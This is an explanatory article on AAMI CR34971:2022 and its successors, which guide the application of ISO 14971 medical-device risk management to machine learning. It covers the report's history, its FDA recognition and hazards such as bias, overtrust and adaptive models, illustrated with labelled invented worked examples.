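# AAMI CR34971:2022, the consensus report on applying ISO 14971 to artificial intelligence and machine learning

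## What is CR34971, and what does ISO 14971 already require?

AAMI CR34971:2022 is a guidance document on managing the risks of medical devices that use machine learning. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US nonprofit that develops standards for health technology, published it in 2022 as *Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971 to Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. It is for manufacturers and anyone else who manages the risks of such devices under ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management. TIR34971, a technical information report from 2023, has replaced it, and AAMI's catalogue now lists CR34971 as "Historical".

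AAMI sells the full 35-page text. Anyone can read the scope clause, AAMI's short description, and the opening pages of the joint text that AAMI and the British Standards Institution (BSI) published in 2023. Most of what a manufacturer has to do comes from ISO 14971, so that standard needs explaining first.

### From hazard to harm

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the third edition of *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* in December 2019. A catalogue listing shows that ISO confirmed this edition in March 2025. The standard applies to all medical devices, including software and laboratory diagnostics.

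Terms such as hazard and risk have more precise meanings in ISO 14971 than in ordinary speech. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to one or more hazards. A hazard can be present in a device for years without hurting anyone, because something must first expose people to it. The manufacturer therefore has to identify the foreseeable sequences or combinations of events that can lead from the hazard to a hazardous situation.

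An infusion pump delivers fluids into a patient at a controlled rate. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) lists over-delivery among the hazards of these pumps. Among the causes of a wrong dose entry, it lists a failure of key "de-bounce", the filter that stops one key press from counting as two. The following invented case is based on that failure.

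| Link in the chain | Infusion pump |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Over-delivery of an opioid painkiller |
| Foreseeable sequence of events | The key filter fails. A nurse presses 5 once, the pump registers 55, and the nurse starts the infusion without noticing. |
| Hazardous situation | The drug flows into the patient at eleven times the intended rate |
| Harm | The patient's breathing slows, with brain injury or death if nobody intervenes |

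Other sequences of events can lead to uncontrolled delivery. The FDA's list includes a pump that stands much higher than the infusion site, so that the drug flows in unintentionally. One hazardous situation can also lead to several harms. Jos van Vroonhoven, who convened the international working group responsible for the standard, treats each harm as a separate risk in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* (2019). Van Vroonhoven warns against looking only at the worst case, because a milder harm that happens often can be the higher risk.

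Risk itself is the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The probability can be split in two:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the double-key error reaches the patient in 1 of every 10,000 infusions, and that 1 in 20 patients who get the excess dose are seriously injured before someone stops the pump. Then P1 is 0.0001, P2 is 0.05, and P, their product, is 0.000005, or 1 serious injury in 200,000 infusions.

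The split is optional but useful, because the two factors tend to need different evidence and different remedies. Engineers can test how often a key filter fails, but estimating how patients respond to an overdose takes clinical evidence. A screen that makes the nurse confirm the rate lowers P1, while a breathing monitor with an alarm lowers only P2.

### The process, from plan to post-production

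The work begins with a risk management plan covering the whole life cycle of the device. The plan has to contain the criteria by which the manufacturer will later judge whether a risk is acceptable, which prevents, or at least discourages, the manufacturer from choosing them after seeing the results. ISO 14971 requires objective criteria but specifies no acceptable levels of risk, so two makers of similar devices can set different levels. The manufacturer's top management defines the policy for setting the criteria. According to van Vroonhoven, that policy has to take into account the regulations of the countries where the device will be sold, the relevant international standards, the generally acknowledged state of the art, and the known concerns of stakeholders. Some regulations leave little room for choice, for instance by requiring manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible. A chart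 of probability against severity can help, but van Vroonhoven stresses that it does not by itself amount to the criteria.

The next step is risk analysis. The manufacturer first documents the device's intended use, which covers its medical purpose, patients, users, setting and operating principle. It also documents reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. This misuse may be deliberate. Sabotage is usually excluded, but van Vroonhoven notes that an attack by hackers can be foreseeable enough to count. The manufacturer then identifies the characteristics of the device that could affect safety, such as the accuracy of its measurements or the skill it requires of the user. It uses these to identify hazards and sequences of events, in both normal and fault conditions, and estimates the risk for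 each hazardous situation it finds.

In risk evaluation, the manufacturer compares each estimated risk with the criteria in the plan. A risk that meets the criteria needs no further work and counts as residual risk. The manufacturer must apply risk control to any risk that does not meet them.

Risk control follows an order of preference. The best option is a design that makes the hazardous situation impossible, such as an electrical device whose live parts nobody can touch. If that cannot be done, the manufacturer adds protective measures such as covers, barriers and alarms. Warnings, instructions and training come last. The manufacturer has to verify that each measure is in place and works, and then estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the controls. If the residual risk is still too high and further reduction is not practicable, the manufacturer may weigh it against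 the device's medical benefit. If the benefit does not outweigh the risk, the manufacturer can modify the device, restrict its intended use (for example, by excluding a vulnerable group of patients) or abandon development.

Controls can create new risks, and the manufacturer has to check for these too. In the pump example, the breathing alarm could give nuisance alarms, which the FDA lists among the reasons users miss or ignore a pump's notifications.

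Once every individual risk is acceptable, the manufacturer evaluates the overall residual risk, since many small risks can add up to a large one. The 2019 edition requires a single evaluation that weighs all the residual risks together against the benefits of the intended use, using a method the plan must specify in advance. Under the previous edition, the manufacturer first tested the overall risk against its criteria and considered the benefits only if that test failed. The manufacturer also has to tell users about significant residual risks, describing what can go wrong even when everyone follows the instructions, so that a doctor can choose another device for a particular patient. This disclosure is separate from warnings, which are instructions for avoiding harm.

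The manufacturer then conducts a risk management review before the device goes on sale, checking that it has carried out the plan, that the overall residual risk is acceptable and that it has methods in place for collecting information later. People with the appropriate authority sign the resulting report.

The last stage, production and post-production activities, continues for as long as the device is in use. The manufacturer sets up a system for gathering information, actively collects it instead of waiting for complaints, reviews it for relevance to safety, and acts on what it finds. If there is a new hazard, a risk that is no longer acceptable or a change in the state of the art, the manufacturer reviews the risk management file again and sometimes takes action on devices already on the market.

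### Two meanings of "risk"

A company that builds machine-learning devices is likely to encounter other standards that define "risk" differently from ISO 14971. ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 23894, the general standards on AI terminology and AI risk management, define it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, as ISO (2026) notes in the final draft of its specification on machine learning in medical devices. This definition matches the one in ISO 31000, a standard for managing risk in organisations of any kind.

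Some events are risks under one definition but not the other. Risk under ISO 31000 includes opportunities as well as threats, because an effect on objectives can be good or bad, and the objectives are the organisation's own. A six-month delay in launching a diagnostic product is a risk under ISO 31000 but not under ISO 14971, because a delay to the company's plans doesn't meet ISO 14971's definition of harm and business risk management is outside its scope. A rare misdiagnosis that could kill a patient is a risk under ISO 14971 even if it threatens none of the company's goals.

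Van Vroonhoven concludes that ISO 31000 is unsuitable for managing safety risks in product development. Van Vroonhoven has a stake in the rival standard, ISO 14971, but the practical point holds. A risk register built on ISO/IEC 23894 cannot serve as the file that ISO 14971 requires until someone separates out the entries that involve harm and estimates a probability and a severity for each.

### What CR34971 adds

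According to AAMI, CR34971 adds nothing to these obligations. AAMI describes the report as a companion to the US edition of ISO 14971, which it adopted verbatim as an American National Standard (2019), and says the report provides no new risk management process and does not expand the requirements. The 2022 report's scope clause also says that it leaves the ISO 14971 process unchanged and gives information to guide its application. The open preview of the joint text, BSI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), repeats both statements.

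CR34971's contribution is to help manufacturers see risks they might miss. According to the 2022 scope clause, the report covers machine-learning devices throughout their life cycle and addresses the same types of risk as ISO 14971, concentrating on those that machine learning increases or creates. Under the clause, these risks relate to data management, feature extraction (deriving from raw data the properties that a model works with), algorithm training, evaluation, and cyber and information security. The 2023 joint text adds bias, health inequity and safety to this list.

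Judging by its contents page, the 2023 text is mostly guidance for the analysis stage. Its main clauses follow the order of ISO 14971, so a reader can lay the two documents side by side. The clause on identifying characteristics related to safety takes up about six of the fifteen pages before the annexes. Risk control, overall residual risk, risk management review and post-production activities share roughly two, although an annex gives examples of possible control measures.

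The claim that CR34971 adds no requirements is formally correct. In ISO 14971, "shall" marks what a manufacturer must do to comply and "should" marks a recommendation. BSI explains that the recommendations in the joint text use "should", so a manufacturer can comply with ISO 14971 without reading CR34971. But ISO 14971 already requires manufacturers to identify the hazards of their devices and take account of the state of the art. Once a professional body has published a list of machine-learning hazards, it becomes harder to argue that one of them was unforeseeable. The guidance may well therefore raise what a reviewer expects under ISO 14971.

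CR34971 is about machine learning, although its title also names artificial intelligence. According to AAMI's description, this is because many techniques can support AI, people who talk about AI often mean machine learning specifically, and machine-learning systems are often more complicated and opaque than the alternatives. The 2023 text drops the term "AI" after its introduction to avoid confusion. The name of a technique doesn't always show whether it is machine learning. AAMI lists decision trees among the techniques behind AI, but a decision tree can be either rules that a clinician wrote by hand or a model that an algorithm fitted to patient records. Only the second is machine learning in the sense relevant here, because its parameters come from data.

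### Four kinds of document

Four types of document carry this guidance or its successors, and their names are poor guides to their force.

CR34971 is a consensus report, a type of document that AAMI introduced in 2019 to give quick advice on narrow topics where data are scarce, practice varies or people are confused. TechNation's article on AAMI's first consensus report (2019) explains that these reports draw on the knowledge of a select group and skip the formal process of a standard. In TechNation's article on the FDA's recognition of CR34971, Pat Baird, co-chair of AAMI's AI committee, says that a consensus report is less detailed than a standard or a technical information report.

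TIR34971 is a technical information report. A technical committee and the AAMI Standards Board approve such reports, but without the full process of public review and resolution of all comments that a standard goes through, according to the notice AAMI prints in them (for example, in *Design of training and instructional materials for medical devices*, 2013). Technical information reports may also include differing views. The newer designation carries more weight, but AAMI (2023) described the content as substantively the same as the consensus report's when it announced TIR34971, so Baird's point about detail hardly applies here.

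BS/AAMI 34971 is a British Standard in the form of a guide. BSI has no technical information reports, so it made the same technical content a British Standard. BSI cautions readers not to quote the guide as if it were a specification or a code of practice, and says that complying with a British Standard gives no immunity from legal obligations.

ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2 in June 2026 as a technical specification, a form it generally uses for subjects that are still developing, where a full International Standard may come later. National members of ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission, voted on the final draft between February and May 2026. Despite its name, the specification is guidance, like CR34971, and ISO's draft has the same disclaimer that it adds no new process and does not expand the requirements of ISO 14971.

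## Who wrote the report, and how did it become a joint AAMI/BSI document?

A small task force of AAMI's Artificial Intelligence Committee wrote CR34971. The idea is older than the committee and came from workshops that AAMI and BSI began holding in 2018, with British and American regulators taking part.

### The workshops and the two papers, 2018 to 2020

The first workshop was in London in September 2018 and the second in Washington the following month. BSI and AAMI ran the project with support from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and experts from the FDA participated. In London, participants discussed what AI changes for medical devices and where existing rules and standards left gaps. In Washington, they examined those gaps more closely, especially the lack of agreed terminology. They also compared existing standards with the safety and performance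 principles of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group of national regulators.

Rowley, Turpin and Walton wrote up the results for BSI and AAMI in 2019 in *The emergence of artificial intelligence and machine learning algorithms in healthcare*. They found no standards that covered the definition, development, deployment or maintenance of AI in healthcare. They also described three new challenges: the autonomy of AI systems, outputs that can change as a system learns, and the difficulty of explaining how a system reached its output.

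The suggestion that led to CR34971 comes at the end of the paper's passage on validation. Someone at the workshops proposed writing new guidance, as a "state of the art" supplement to ISO 14971, to help AI developers through the risk management process. The paper's five recommendations did not include this idea. They were for a task force, a mapping of existing standards, work on terminology, guidance on validation and a communications plan. The mapping was the closest to it, since one of its aims was to find gaps in the standards on AI risks.

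The workshops and the later report differed on information security. Workshop participants generally agreed that AI posed no known information security challenges beyond those of other software, though Rowley and colleagues note that the workshops did not discuss the subject in detail. CR34971's scope clause lists cyber and information security among the risks that machine learning increases or creates.

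AAMI and BSI held two more workshops in 2019, in London and in Arlington, Virginia. Their follow-up paper, *Machine Learning AI in Medical Devices* (2020), lists 15 participants for London and 16 for Arlington. One came from the MHRA and one from the FDA. Others came from manufacturers such as Boston Scientific, GE Healthcare, Philips and Johnson & Johnson, from hospitals in London and Birmingham, and from the American Medical Association. According to a note under the list, taking part did not mean that individuals or government agencies endorsed the paper. The FDA employee's presence therefore shows that the agency was following the work, but not that it agreed with the conclusions.

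The 2020 paper's four main authors were Emily Hoefer and Joe Lewelling of AAMI, Pat Baird of Philips, and Rob Turpin of BSI, who had also co-written the first paper. This time the request for risk management guidance was explicit, as Recommendation 6 of seven was to develop it for applying ISO 14971 to AI as a medical technology. In clause 15, the authors argue that the core activities of risk management can stay the same, but that systems that learn from data bring new hazards and ways to fail. For example, a more autonomous device leaves less room for risk controls that depend on a person stepping in, and an opaque model makes quality assurance harder.

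CR34971 takes the same approach, keeping the process and adding the hazards. The introduction to the 2023 joint text, which can be read in the open preview, reuses the 2020 paper's account of how machine learning differs from rule-based software. It also repeats the paper's example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, but with the snow behind the wolves instead of the huskies.

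### Drafting the consensus report

After publishing the 2020 paper, AAMI launched its Artificial Intelligence Committee to do the work the paper had identified. The trade magazine 24x7 reported that the committee included representatives of BSI, the FDA and machine learning developers, and that it was working with experts from a matching BSI committee to draft the risk guidance.

The first version was mainly AAMI's work. TechNation reports that a small task force within AAMI's committee developed CR34971, then the full committee and BSI's risk analysis experts reviewed it, and the committee approved it. AAMI's foreword to the joint text, in the preview from BSI, similarly says that AAMI developed the document as a consensus report and provided it to BSI for comments and input.

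Baird, who co-chaired the committee and was a senior regulatory specialist at Philips, is the only task force member named in AAMI's accounts. The full committee had clinical, manufacturing, regulatory, information technology and risk management expertise. FDA liaisons also helped develop CR34971, as part of the action plan on AI-based medical software that the agency released in early 2021. Industry experts normally help write standards, but this means that people whose employers would later use the guidance had a say in how demanding it would be.

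The task force began by reviewing the literature on machine-learning failures in several industries outside medicine, to learn, as Baird put it, from those who had gone before. One pattern was that development teams often had data but didn't know how people would use the product, so they made assumptions that were logical but wrong. For example, a team with thousands of chest X-rays and no hospital experience may not know that staff often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, and that the type of machine is therefore a clue to the patient's condition. This finding explains why a report on risk management has an annex on personnel qualifications. AAMI's accounts don't list the industries or describe how the task force chose the cases, so it is hard to judge how thorough the review was.

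The task force also read prepublication drafts, including some on bias, from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the subcommittee that writes AI standards for all sectors. It modelled CR34971's structure on ISO/TR 24971, the general guidance on using ISO 14971, and specifically on the part about in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood or tissue. Baird said this was to make the report easy to use for people who already knew ISO 14971. The model also suits the subject because blood tests, like much diagnostic software that uses machine learning, usually harm patients indirectly, when a wrong result leads to the wrong treatment.

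AAMI chose a consensus report because it was faster. Standards and technical information reports can take a long time, Baird told TechNation, and "we can't wait" on topics that change as quickly as AI. Rowley and colleagues had warned in 2019 that traditional standards development could struggle to keep pace with AI. The technical information report, TIR34971, came out in March 2023, so the consensus report gave manufacturers the guidance at most about 14 months earlier. However, TIR34971 might well have taken longer without a finished text to start from.

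The exact publication date of CR34971 is uncertain. The best evidence is the report's designation, which gives the year as 2022 but no month. BSI's online catalogue dates AAMI's report to 31 July 2021, while the GlobalSpec catalogue gives 1 January 2022. The July date conflicts with the designation and may belong to a draft. BSI's reference number for the draft British Standard begins with "21", which suggests that a version of the text was already circulating in 2021. The January date is probably a placeholder, because GlobalSpec also dates TIR34971 to 1 January 2023, more than two months before the date BSI's catalogue gives for that document.

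### What FDA recognition means

The FDA recognised CR34971 around the start of 2023. US law allows the agency to recognise consensus standards that manufacturers can then use to satisfy parts of a premarket submission, the file a company sends to the FDA before selling a device. Matt Williams, AAMI's vice president of standards, said that declaring conformity with a recognised standard may reduce the supporting test documentation in the submission (AAMI, 2023).

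A declaration of conformity with CR34971 shows less than one for many other standards, because CR34971 is only guidance. An electrical safety standard can set limits that a laboratory can test, but declaring conformity with CR34971 can show little more than that the manufacturer considered it. The manufacturer still has to show that the risks of its own device are acceptable. The FDA's recognition of the document does not mean that it has found any particular device safe, and using a recognised standard remains voluntary.

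Lewelling said that CR34971 was the first AI-focused document the FDA had recognised. It was also AAMI's first recognised consensus report. The FDA's notice lists the title and a recognition number, 13-124, but does not describe the document as a first, so that claim depends on AAMI's account.

That notice, FDA's *Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997* (2023), appeared on 2 August 2023, about seven months after AAMI reported the recognition. The dates differ because the FDA's searchable database includes standards that the agency has decided to recognise but has not yet announced in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. By the time the notice appeared, AAMI had already replaced the report with TIR34971.

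The FDA did not replace CR34971 with the new version, TIR34971, in its next three updates. The 7 August 2023 list made no changes to the software category, where CR34971 appears. The March 2024 list added three software standards, but not TIR34971. The 24 June 2024 update (Federal Register, 2024) neither added TIR34971 nor withdrew CR34971. Manufacturers in mid-2024 could therefore use the current TIR34971 or the outdated CR34971, but the FDA had announced recognition only of CR34971.

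The agency has updated the list several times since then, so a manufacturer citing either document should check its current status in the database. Arnett (2026) reported that a February 2026 update added CR515, another AAMI consensus report on machine learning, this one covering cybersecurity.

### One text for two publishers

AAMI and BSI had planned from the start to turn the consensus report into a more formal document, and both organisations contributed authors to this revision. BSI's *How to tackle hazards in AI medical devices using BS AAMI 34971* (2023) describes how a BSI drafting panel worked with an AAMI drafting panel to agree on a common text.

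The British committee, CH/210/4, specialises in risk analysis for medical devices. The American committee was the AI committee that had produced the consensus report. Both received the text for comment, and AAMI's committee then voted on whether to approve it.

BSI's catalogue dates the technical information report, AAMI's *Application of ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), to 14 March 2023. The British Standard came into effect on 31 May, and AAMI announced both documents on 7 June. AAMI and BSI share the copyright. AAMI expected the British Standard to bring the guidance to more readers. According to BSI, the aim from the start was for ISO and IEC to base international guidance on it, and the panels wrote it with that in mind.

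### Did the content change?

AAMI said in its June announcement that the content stayed substantively the same between the 2022 and 2023 texts. It also mentioned minor differences in spelling and formatting between the American and British versions of the 2023 text.

The free material allows a partial check of AAMI's statement.

| Feature | CR34971 (2022) | Joint text (2023) | Basis for the comparison |
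|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971 to Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning | Application of ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence – Guide | Catalogue entries and the 2023 preview |
| Risks listed in the scope | Data management, feature extraction, algorithm training, evaluation, cyber and information security | The same, plus bias, health inequity and safety | Scope clauses of both texts |
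| Main topics | Data management; bias; data storage, security and privacy; overtrust; adaptive systems | The same five | AAMI's descriptions |
| Annexes | Risk management process, examples, autonomous systems, personnel qualifications | The same four subjects | AAMI's description for 2022, contents page for 2023 |
| Length of the AAMI edition | 35 pages | 33 pages | Catalogue entries |

Most of this supports AAMI. Apart from the three added risks, the scope clause of AAMI's 2023 edition matches the 2022 clause almost word for word. The introductions also overlap. A passage about the danger to patients and to trust in healthcare, which AAMI quoted from the consensus report, appears unchanged in the 2023 preview. The new title puts machine learning first, but machine learning was already the focus in 2022. The two-page difference could be due to layout.

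The three additions to the scope are the main sign of a change, but they probably change less than they seem to. Bias was already one of the report's main topics in 2022, so adding it to the scope clause made the clause match the report. Safety is the subject of ISO 14971 as a whole, so mentioning it adds no new information about machine learning.

That leaves health inequity. The 2022 report already warned that AI could increase inequalities, but the drafting panels may have wanted to give the subject more prominence. In a sentence about the lack of real-world experience with AI devices, the 2023 introduction says that manufacturers may "fail to identify hazards, and inequities, misunderstand the technology" or underestimate the risk. The words "and inequities" interrupt the list, which hints that someone added them to a finished sentence, but the 2022 report may have had the same wording.

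None of this shows whether the practical guidance changed. The most useful parts for a manufacturer are the questions about a device's characteristics in clause 5 and the tables of hazards and possible risk controls in Annex B, which are both behind the paywall. An annex can gain or lose individual hazards even if its subject stays the same. A manufacturer whose risk management file relies on CR34971 would have to compare the two paid texts line by line to be sure the file still covers everything in the current guidance.

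## Which machine-learning hazards does it tell manufacturers to look for?

CR34971 groups its hazards under five topics: data management; bias; data storage, security and privacy; overtrust; and adaptive systems. AAMI lists these topics publicly, but the clauses that explain them are in the paid text. Two outside documents show part of what those clauses contain.

A peer-reviewed article on medical imaging software (Hill, 2024, in *AI in imaging*) lists the individual entries under four of the five topics. Hill quotes an introduction that differs slightly from the one in the 2023 preview, so the list probably comes from the 2022 report.

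The other comes from the Saudi Food and Drug Authority (SFDA). The risk section of its *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) technologies* (2022) shares several near-identical sentences with AAMI's text, including the list of risks in the 2022 scope clause. SFDA very likely worked from CR34971, so its questions and controls are a fair guide to AAMI's, although any one of them could be SFDA's own addition. Neither document has much detail on how the failures arise. The 2020 paper by AAMI and BSI is the best openly available source on that.

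| Topic | Entries in Hill's list |
|---|---|
| Data management ("data quality" in Hill) | Incorrect, incomplete and subjective data; underfitting; overfitting; proxy measure |
| Bias | Selection bias; confounding variables; non-normality; proxy variables; implicit bias; group attribution bias; experimental bias |
| Data storage, security and privacy | Privacy failures; bias due to privacy; inability to contact the patient |
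| Overtrust | Overconfidence; perceived risk; user workload; self-confidence; variation in social trust |
| Adaptive systems | None |

Many of these entries are not hazards as ISO 14971 defines them. A heavy workload harms a patient only indirectly, for example when a tired doctor accepts a wrong result. A manufacturer therefore has to work out what sequence of events could lead from each entry to harm, instead of just copying the list into its risk management file.

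### Learning, autonomy and inexplicability

The guidance starts from three differences between machine-learning devices and software that follows fixed rules. According to BSI's 2023 preview, machine-learning systems can accumulate data and learn from it. They can change their processes and outputs in response, with little or no clinician oversight, which the preview calls autonomy. Even well-trained clinicians may find it hard to understand why a system produced an output, which the preview calls inexplicability.

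Besides leaving less room for human intervention, these differences make errors harder to trace. Engineers can trace a wrong output from rule-based software to a rule that somebody wrote, but a learned error may come from a pattern in the data that nobody noticed. AAMI and BSI point out that it is difficult to find the root cause of an incident when nobody properly understands how the system works.

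The documents use "autonomy" differently. In BSI's *Consultation on new guidelines for the application of ISO 14971*, about the 2021 draft, Rob Turpin writes of the autonomy that systems bring to clinical and management practice, and lists the ability to change over time separately. A device that treats patients without a doctor but never updates itself is autonomous in Turpin's sense but not in the preview's.

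### Data management

A model can learn only from its data, and AAMI and BSI consider data quality at least as important as the algorithm. Records can be wrong or incomplete. Labels can be inconsistent, so a model may treat "heart attack" at one hospital and "myocardial infarction" at another as two conditions. Labels can also be subjective, as when radiologists disagree about a faint shadow on a scan.

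Underfitting and overfitting are problems with training more than with data. An underfitted model is too simple to capture the real pattern, while an overfitted one has learned the peculiarities of its training cases and does worse on new ones. A proxy measure is a convenient substitute for what the developer wants to know, as when a developer uses hospital admission to represent severity of illness.

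These faults affect patients through wrong outputs. Rowley and colleagues warned in 2019 that when several algorithms work together, a small discrepancy in the input can become a larger error in the final output that may be hard to find. Good data can also be unsuitable for a new task. AAMI and BSI give the example of a driving app that directed people fleeing the 2017 California wildfires towards the fire because the roads there had less traffic.

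The main control is to check the data before training and then test the model on data from a different source. Hill explains that the second step is necessary because cross-validation, which developers often use when they are short of labelled images, tests the model on images from the same source as the training images. Developers divide one dataset into equal parts, train on all but one, test on the remaining part, and repeat until each part has served as the test. Hill cites a systematic review in which studies that used an independent dataset reported much lower accuracy than studies that used cross-validation. SFDA asks for reference data from several medical centres, and asks that the data used in registration tests be kept from the public so that nobody can train on them.

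Automatic filters for bad data are a weaker control. AAMI and BSI note that engineers must base them on assumptions about what the data will look like, and the filters fail when those assumptions are wrong.

### Bias

Selection bias arises when the people in the data differ from the people the device will serve. A confounding variable is a third factor connected to both the input and the outcome. A proxy variable is an input that stands in for something else, as the type of X-ray machine can stand in for how ill the patient is. Non-normality means the data don't follow the bell-shaped distribution that some statistical methods assume. The other entries on Hill's list concern people's judgement, such as group attribution bias, which is the assumption that what is true of some members of a group is true of them all.

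A dataset can be skewed for good reason. AAMI and BSI describe a dataset made up only of people over 70 as intentional bias, which is reasonable for studying conditions of old age. The skew becomes a problem when the manufacturer claims more than the data support.

The wolf and husky classifier is an example of a model that learned an irrelevant pattern. Of the two AAMI/BSI versions of the story, the 2023 one correctly puts the snow behind the wolves. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

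Ribeiro and colleagues trained this bad classifier on purpose, which neither AAMI/BSI text mentions, to see whether people would notice the flaw. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who all had some training in machine learning. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. They then showed the students the same pictures with the parts that had driven each prediction highlighted. The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned the snow or background rose from 12 to 25. The study had no comparison group, so part of the change may have come from asking the same questions twice.

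The example shows that a model can use an irrelevant background if the background predicts the label, but it can't show how often this happens by accident. The same paper has better evidence on that point. Ribeiro and colleagues used a well-known public dataset to train a classifier to separate online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It scored 94% on posts it had not seen, but it relied on words such as "Posting" that had nothing to do with religion and that nobody had planted. On websites about the same two subjects, it scored 57.3%, not much better than chance. AAMI and BSI mention a medical case, a Stanford tool for detecting skin cancer that treated a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer.

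### An invented example: the pneumonia detector

An average can also obscure bias. AAMI and BSI describe a dataset of chest X-rays from men aged 18 to 30, half of whom have pneumonia, which they note cannot represent pneumonia in women. A model trained on it might still work on women, but only a test on women can show that. The following example starts from their dataset and uses invented numbers.

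| Link in the chain | Pneumonia detector |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A false negative result |
| Foreseeable sequence of events | The manufacturer trains the model only on young men. The model misses more cases in women. A doctor accepts a negative result. |
| Hazardous situation | A woman with pneumonia goes home without treatment |
| Harm | The infection worsens and causes serious injury or death |

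Suppose a hospital uses the detector on 2,000 men and 2,000 women, and 10% of each group have pneumonia. The detector's sensitivity, the share of ill people it flags, is 95% for men and 80% for women. Doctors accept every negative result, and one in ten missed patients suffers serious harm. The manufacturer's plan allows at most a 0.15% probability of serious harm per person scanned.

| | Men | Women | Pooled |
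|---|---|---|---|
| People scanned | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| People with pneumonia | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| P1, probability of a missed case | 0.5% | 2% | 1.25% |
| P2, probability that a missed case leads to serious harm | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| P, probability of serious harm | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.125% |
| Result against the 0.15% limit | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The pooled figure is within the limit even though the risk for women is above it and four times the risk for men. The pooled figure also depends on the hospital's mix of patients. If more than two-thirds of them were women, the pooled figure for the same device would be above the limit too.

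The best control is to add X-rays of women to the training data and test the new model on women separately. To meet the limit, its sensitivity for women would have to reach 85%, which means missing 30 cases instead of 40. The manufacturer could instead make the detector flag fainter signs, but it would then also flag more healthy people, some of whom would get unnecessary antibiotics. Having a radiologist read every negative scan would be a protective measure. Telling users about the lower sensitivity for women is the weakest option. Restricting the intended use to men would remove women from the calculation, but busy staff might foreseeably use the detector on them anyway.

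Whether this device passes depends on whether the manufacturer calculates one figure or two during risk estimation. The 2023 text covers that step briefly. On the contents page in BSI's preview, risk estimation and risk evaluation both start on page 13 and risk control on page 14, so the three share about two pages, compared with six for safety characteristics. A short clause can still give good advice, but the guidance gives more space to finding hazards than to estimating the size of the risks.

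### Data storage, security and privacy

Changes to stored data can harm patients. AAMI and BSI note that data storage could attract hackers, and that a storage fault could corrupt the data and make any model that depends on them perform worse. Corrupted records in a conventional device may affect only the patients they describe, but if a manufacturer trains a model on them, the error can affect everyone who uses the device.

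Hill's list adds two side effects of privacy protection. "Bias due to privacy" presumably means that the data become less representative when some people withhold their records or developers delete sensitive details. "Inability to contact the patient" probably means that if a developer finds a missed tumour in an anonymous record, nobody can warn the patient.

The publicly available material includes little about AAMI's controls in this area. SFDA wants the risk management plan to cover cybersecurity and, for devices that exchange data with other systems, the risks of connecting to them.

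Participants in the 2018 workshops had seen no information security problem specific to AI. AAMI has since published a separate report on the subject, CR515, *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning* (2025). It covers threats that arise during data collection, design, deployment, use and maintenance. The FDA's database dates its recognition of the report to 22 December 2025, and the notice in the Federal Register (2026) followed on 19 February. According to AAMI (2026), the committee again chose a consensus report because the threats were developing too quickly for a longer process.

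That speed has a drawback. Eric Henry, a quality compliance adviser, told Arnett that CR515 lists valuable considerations but doesn't make clear how they fit into the existing design controls for medical software. Henry recommends basing security work on an established standard, such as IEC 81001-5-1, and adding the points from CR515 where they apply. Recognised standards are officially optional, but Henry has seen the FDA copy text from them into letters about deficient submissions.

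### Overtrust

People overtrust a device when they rely on its output more than its performance justifies. AAMI and BSI compare this with riding in a lift, where passengers don't understand the brakes and cables but reasonably assume that someone has controlled the risks. In 2020, machine learning did not yet have such controls everywhere, but hype encouraged people to trust it anyway. Rowley and colleagues raised the related problem of automation bias, in which a system's recommendation sways a professional's judgement.

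Hill's list gives reasons why trust varies. A radiologist with a hundred scans to read has less time to question each result. A junior doctor with little self-confidence may defer to the device, and someone who sees the task as low-risk may not check its output at all.

Overtrust can also defeat other controls. In the pneumonia example, suppose a radiologist reads every negative scan and catches half of the 40 missed cases in women. The probability of serious harm falls to 0.1%, and the device passes. If the radiologist sees the detector's answer first and catches only one in five, 32 women go untreated, the probability is 0.16%, and the device fails. A manufacturer that relies on human review therefore needs to measure how well people review results after seeing the device's answer.

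SFDA's questions for risk analysis cover how strongly the information influences the user, whether the user can detect errors, and whether the algorithm offers several options with the likelihood that each is appropriate. RegDesk, a regulatory software company, adds in its summary of the Saudi guidance that manufacturers should check that the user interface does not unduly influence the user. The Saudi list also includes the opposite failure, in which a user who lacks confidence in the device ignores a correct warning. Simply telling users to be sceptical could therefore make them more likely to ignore correct warnings.

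### Adaptive systems

A locked model stays the same until someone updates it. An adaptive model changes during use, so the validation a manufacturer did before launch may soon not cover the device in use. CR34971 cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Microsoft had to disable it after online pranksters taught it racist language.

A medical device could learn errors even if nobody deliberately feeds it bad data. Suppose the pneumonia detector updates itself from radiologists' final reports. If the radiologists trust it too much and sign off its missed cases as healthy, it learns to classify such scans as healthy and may miss more of them.

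Locked models have a different problem, in that the model stays the same while patients, equipment or habits change. SFDA calls this data drift or use drift. In AAMI's announcement, Baird says that AI systems, data and cloud services will change in ways manufacturers cannot control, so for both types of model they should have a way to respond ready before something goes wrong.

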